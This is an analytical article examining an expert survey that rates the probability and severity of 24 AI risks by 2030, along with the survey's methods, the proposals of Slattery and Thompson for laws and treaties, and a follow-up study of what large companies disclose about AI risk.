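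A million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or a global loss of privacy would each count as a catastrophe, so the 21% estimate covers any of these outcomes, not just a million deaths. Treating a million deaths and a $100 billion loss as equally severe implies a price of $100,000 per life, which few people would accept. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the harm would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole were flourishing.

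Some experts may have seen the financial threshold as even lower. In several comments, experts wrote that AI-assisted scams or cyberattacks already exceed the catastrophic level of $20 billion a year, presumably $100 billion divided by five. Anyone who read the scale this way would give a high probability of catastrophe even if crime just continued as it is. The team had already raised the threshold from $10 billion because some risks cause more damage than that every year. This left a gap in the scale, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no level to choose. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems and think agreeing on a better scale would take a separate Delphi study.

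It is also unclear whether the experts were rating all the harm connected with AI or only the harm that AI adds. During the survey, one participant asked whether to compare an AI system with "some non-AI status quo". In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a post on the effective altruism forum, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. He suggested that if they would hardly change, AI might not have increased the risks, and might just have become associated with them because people use it for almost everything.

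The scale worked worst for AI welfare, the risk of mistreating AI systems that might be sentient. None of its ten kinds of harm covered harm to AI, so the team told experts to use the human rights column and adjust it. The experts found this difficult. One thought there was almost certainly no risk, but that if AI systems could suffer, the result might be far worse than all factory farming. The team left AI welfare out of the main figures and warned that its low rating doesn't mean the experts thought it unimportant. The claim that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe still includes AI welfare.

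### Specialists and forecasters

The team selected the panel's members for their knowledge of AI risk, not for a record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, people with such a record. The team still chose specialists because distinguishing between 24 technical risks takes knowledge that general forecasters lack.

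That is a better defence of the ranking than of the percentages. If all the specialists exaggerated equally, the order would stay the same. But each risk had a different group of raters, so if weapons experts are more prone to alarm than privacy experts, the order is affected too.

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates of the chance of catastrophe, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The panel's figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the top of that range. Saeri and colleagues reply that the tournaments used a far stricter definition of catastrophe. One tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths instead of one million.

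They also say that the panel's judgements are broadly consistent, to within a factor of ten, with estimates from forecasting platforms, and cite a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. This is weak support, because a factor of ten is the difference between 2% and 20%, and 1,000 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million. Neither comparison can settle whether the panel's numbers are too high. The best test would be to give forecasters the same questions and the same scale. The authors describe the figures as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. Slattery told Burnham, "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen."

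### Who would suffer, and who should act

The experts also rated seven groups on two five-point scales, vulnerability and responsibility. Vulnerability combined how much a group depends on or deals with AI and how badly a failure would hurt it. Responsibility combined a group's duty to act, its ability to act and its part in causing the harm.

The experts rated AI users and affected stakeholders (people whom AI affects even if they don't use it) as the most vulnerable, with a median of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. But they rated affected stakeholders' responsibility at a median of only 2 or 3 for most risks. They assigned the most responsibility, a median of 4 or 5, to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies). Companies that provide computing power and data had a median vulnerability of 2 for most risks, with exceptions such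 as environmental harm and cyberattacks.

Saeri and colleagues note that it is normal for the people most vulnerable to a risk to differ from those responsible for preventing it. Airline passengers are the most vulnerable to a crash, but engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing one. But aviation has mandatory standards and liability rules that push the responsible people to act, and in their view AI has few equivalents.

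A minority of the experts disputed the ratings. One compared AI to a knife and argued that holding the manufacturer responsible for crimes would only lead to blunt knives. Another thought that blaming governance actors for AI risks was like blaming judges for crime, since their job is to hold others responsible. That objection points to a weakness in the question, because governments may have a strong duty to act while causing little of the harm, and a single rating can't show the difference. Few panel members worked for governments or leading AI companies, so the groups rated most responsible also had little say in the ratings.

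The experts judged information, finance and national security the most vulnerable of 14 sectors. Information, which includes publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications, was most exposed to disinformation and loss of privacy. National security was most exposed to weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities, and finance to fraud, attacks on AI systems and system failures. MIT Sloan also lists health care and education as especially exposed.

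The experts rated accommodation, food and other services among the least vulnerable sectors, but that category also includes charities and religious groups. One expert objected that cyberattacks on such organisations can be especially harmful, and cited a 2022 attack on the International Committee of the Red Cross that exposed the data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people. A charity that relied on its sector's average rating could badly underestimate its own vulnerability.

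Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded the survey and reviewed its design, is in one of the most exposed sectors. Two of the paper's 188 authors list the bank as their affiliation, though neither is on the core research team. The bank's review could have affected which questions the team asked, but there is no sign that it biased the answers, and the team has published the data so that others can check.

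## What do Slattery and Thompson say should be done, and does the evidence support them?

Slattery and Thompson both want the people who build and govern AI to do more about its risks, and Slattery thinks this may take laws and treaties. In August 2024, when the team released the Repository, they talked mainly about gaps in people's knowledge. Slattery told ITPro he worried that decision-makers would rely on incomplete overviews and develop "collective blind spots". He told Forbes, in a comment that MIT News reproduced, that this could waste resources and leave society more vulnerable.

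In an interview for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (2024), he offered modest practical advice, suggesting that organisations worried about attacks on their AI systems could use penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in. He was also surprised that only 12% of frameworks mentioned competitive dynamics, which he later described as a cause of other risks.

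Thompson saw the Repository as a checklist. He told ITPro that if everyone focused on one risk and overlooked others that were about as important, "that's something we should notice". To find such gaps, the team planned to have experts rate the risks, then compare the ratings with public documents from AI developers and other companies.

By June 2026 the team had the ratings, and both men were talking about who should act. In MIT Sloan's press release, Thompson called the results "incredibly worrisome" and "a call to arms for those building and governing AI". Slattery told Burnham that a main aim was to work out "who needs to do what differently". He advised executives to examine AI one business process at a time, both for possible returns and for threats to their products, and to keep doing so because the technology changes so fast. He thought they needn't wait for regulation.

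Neither man appears to have published his own ranking of the risks. In *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, the slides for a talk to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Thompson lists three top risks, the same three that tied for first on the panel's severity scale: cyberattacks and weapons, dangerous capabilities, and competitive dynamics. Slattery explained the panel's results to Burnham but didn't offer a different order. The Behavioral Design Podcast's notes on his 2025 interview mention misinformation, malicious use, systemic failures and existential threats, but don't rank them.

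### Would nuclear power or aviation tolerate a 10% risk?

Thompson said that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be considered intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. In the survey paper, Saeri and colleagues make a similar claim about risk-governance frameworks, saying "many" in one place and "most" in another. They cite two US documents on dam safety but don't give a threshold.

US aviation and nuclear regulators publish risk thresholds. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aircraft, a failure that would probably destroy the plane should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one large early release of radiation per 100,000 years of a reactor's operation. At that rate, a reactor would have a 0.005% chance of such a release over five years, and the 10% figure is 2,000 times as high.

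That comparison sets one reactor against a whole category of AI risk across the world. Suppose instead that all of the world's roughly 400 reactors only just met the benchmark. In five years they would operate for 2,000 reactor-years between them, and the chance of at least one large early release would be:

*1 − 0.99999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2%*

The 10% figure is still about five times as high, so Thompson's claim holds, but by a much smaller margin than the standard for a single reactor suggests.

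The outcomes differ too. A plane crash kills hundreds of people at most, and regulators usually demand lower probabilities for worse accidents, which strengthens Thompson's case. But the panel could also count a $100 billion loss with no deaths as a catastrophe. Several American hurricanes since 2005 have cost more than that, and the country tolerates a substantial chance of another within five years, although a hurricane, unlike an AI release, isn't anyone's decision.

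The numbers also come from different kinds of evidence. Engineers estimate a reactor's failure rate from component tests, operating records and models of how faults combine, and a regulator can check each part. The panel's figures are averages of personal judgements, often about harms with no track record, so they can't be used to show that AI breaches a safety standard, as a failure rate can for a reactor. Thompson's comparison works better as a point about the burden of proof, because a reactor's operator has to show that the risk is low before starting it up, and most AI developers face no similar requirement.

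### Why the probabilities don't add up to a total

The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how much the risks overlap, so it can't be found by adding their probabilities. Counting only 10% for each of the 18 risks above that level would give 180%.

The panel put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. The team didn't ask how much the risks overlap, so the chance of at least one of these two catastrophes could be anywhere from 21.5%, if every weapons catastrophe also counted as a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe, to 42.5%, if the two never coincided. For all the risks together, the range is 21.5% to 100%. Saeri and colleagues say only that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

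If the panel's averages are right, the chance of some catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual is at least 21.5%, so Thompson can make his general warning without a total. He also emphasised how many areas exceed 10%, which strengthens the warning because preventing one kind of disaster would leave many others possible.

But the figures for the 18 risks are not independent. Experts from one panel rated them all on one scale, so a shared tendency to exaggerate would raise every figure. The count also depends on how the Repository divides up the subject. If it had merged weapons with dangerous capabilities, the panel would probably have put 17 risks above 10% instead of 18, even though the danger would be the same.

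### Does competition make laws and treaties necessary?

Slattery's argument in MIT Sloan's press release has four steps:

1. The people best placed to reduce AI risks are not those most likely to suffer from them.
2. AI development is highly competitive.
3. Labs and governments therefore have limited incentives to slow down or invest enough in safety.
4. Laws, treaties and other forms of collective action may therefore become necessary.

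An invented example shows how competition could have this effect. Two labs are deciding whether to test their models for longer. Testing costs a lab $0.5 billion and saves it $1 billion in lawsuits and lost trust, so it pays for itself. But if only one lab tests, it also loses $1.5 billion in sales to its rival.

| | Lab B tests | Lab B doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests** | A gains $0.5bn, B gains $0.5bn | A loses $1bn, B gains $1.5bn |
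| **Lab A doesn't test** | A gains $1.5bn, B loses $1bn | Neither gains anything |

Each lab earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip them and gain nothing, although each would have gained $0.5 billion if both had tested. A law that required testing would make both labs and the public better off. If the labs were in different countries, requiring it of both would take a treaty or two matching laws.

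The survey supports the first step, at least as expert opinion, since the groups that the panel held most responsible were not the ones it rated most vulnerable. Thompson's slides chart this and label the corner for high responsibility and low vulnerability "Underinvestment?". The question mark is justified, because developers and governments both have some incentive to be careful. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts typically rated developers' own vulnerability at 3 or 4 out of 5, which the researchers attribute to lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulation. Governments also have a lot to lose, since national security is one of the most exposed sectors. The survey can't show whether these incentives are enough.

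The link between competition and weak safety has less support. Some experts mentioned race pressures, but the team didn't measure what labs spend on safety or whether rivalry reduces that spending. Saeri and colleagues rely here on economic theory, especially moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the consequences.

Some evidence from outside the survey points the same way. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that nine AI companies graded by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, did worst on existential safety, which includes preventing AI from escaping human control. The institute has long wanted tougher action on catastrophic risk, though, and the grades don't show that competition caused the failings.

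The labs' lobbying also fits the example. In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) examine recent calls for regulation from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A lab that would fall behind if it were cautious alone might well want a rule that binds its rivals. It might also want rules that suit large companies, and some competitors have objected to the proposals.

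The survey team did not ask whether any particular law or treaty would work, or what it would cost. Strict liability, for example, would make a company pay for harm even if it wasn't negligent. That would make carelessness more expensive, but Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, warns that it might not work and could curtail open-source AI. A treaty would raise other questions, such as whether rival governments would sign it and how they would check each other's compliance.

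Slattery says laws and treaties "may become necessary", which is about as strong a claim as this evidence supports. Saeri and colleagues are less cautious in the survey paper, concluding that reducing the risk "requires governance instruments". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* now lists more than 2,200 possible responses from 47 frameworks, sorted by who should act and which risk they address. According to Thompson's slides, the team still wants to ask experts about the feasibility and cost of such measures.

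### Do companies' responses match the experts' concerns?

In October 2026, the team published the comparison it had planned since 2024. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined what 200 of the world's largest listed companies had disclosed about AI risk. Graham wrote the first draft and Saeri ran the analysis. Slattery and Thompson helped conceive the study, edit the paper and raise the money. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for this study too, and some of FutureTech's other funders are among the companies in the sample.

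The sample consisted of the 100 largest companies by market value and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The team gathered 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model coded relevant passages against the Repository's 24 risks, and people checked every result. The team also invited 178 companies to correct any errors, and 16 replied.

A company "acknowledged" a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it didn't describe a response. By this generous standard, 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. The team estimated that 62% of the top 1,000 acknowledged none, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. For this estimate, they counted each randomly chosen company nine times, because 100 of them represented the other 900.

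The next table compares the panel's five most severe risks with the companies' disclosures.

| Risk | Experts' chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Top 100 companies acknowledging it | Top 1,000 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 35% | 16.1% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 0% | 0.9% |
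| False information | 12.8% | 16% | 8.8% |

Of the top 100 companies, 41% acknowledged discrimination, more than any other risk. Across all the risks, the rank correlation between severity and acknowledgement was −0.16, where 1 would mean that companies acknowledged the most severe risks most often. The interval around it runs from −0.54 to 0.28, so there is no clear relationship.

Some of this mismatch is reasonable. A supermarket has little reason to discuss a race between AI developers, and companies use annual reports mainly to tell investors about threats to the company itself. Companies did take some account of their own exposure. Among the top 100, each extra point of sector vulnerability on the panel's five-point scale was associated with a 7.4-percentage-point increase in the chance that a company acknowledged a risk. Even so, companies in sectors that the experts rated extremely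 vulnerable to a risk failed to acknowledge it 77% of the time.

The results for developers are harder to excuse. Thirteen of the top 100 companies build general-purpose AI, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two acknowledged misalignment. Saeri and colleagues note that companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect risks to the public. That fits Slattery's argument about incentives, although a company that doesn't mention a risk in a public document may still be acting on it. Of the top 100, 71 reported some measure against AI risk, so at least three described a measure without acknowledging any of the 24 risks.

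The review also can't show whether AI developers and governments, the two groups the panel held most responsible, are responding in proportion to the danger. The June press release promised an analysis of influential AI developers, but the sample included only listed companies, so it left out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, as well as governments.

Saeri and colleagues propose disclosure in three tiers. Every large company would report on a few common risks, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. Companies would then add the risks their sector is vulnerable to, and finally the risks they are responsible for because of their role in AI. For example, a bank that deploys AI would report on cyberattacks, fraud and the risks of AI systems interacting. Companies would also have to say which risks each of their measures addresses.

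This is the most specific policy that both men have put their names to, and there is some evidence for the general approach. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that after Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. But emissions can be measured in tonnes, while a company could meet a weak AI reporting rule with a paragraph of stock wording. Many companies may already be writing about AI in this way. Jaworski (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, found that 41.2% of UK-listed companies' annual reports for 2025 mentioned AI as a risk, up from 2.8% in 2020, but only 4.3% contained anything substantive about it.
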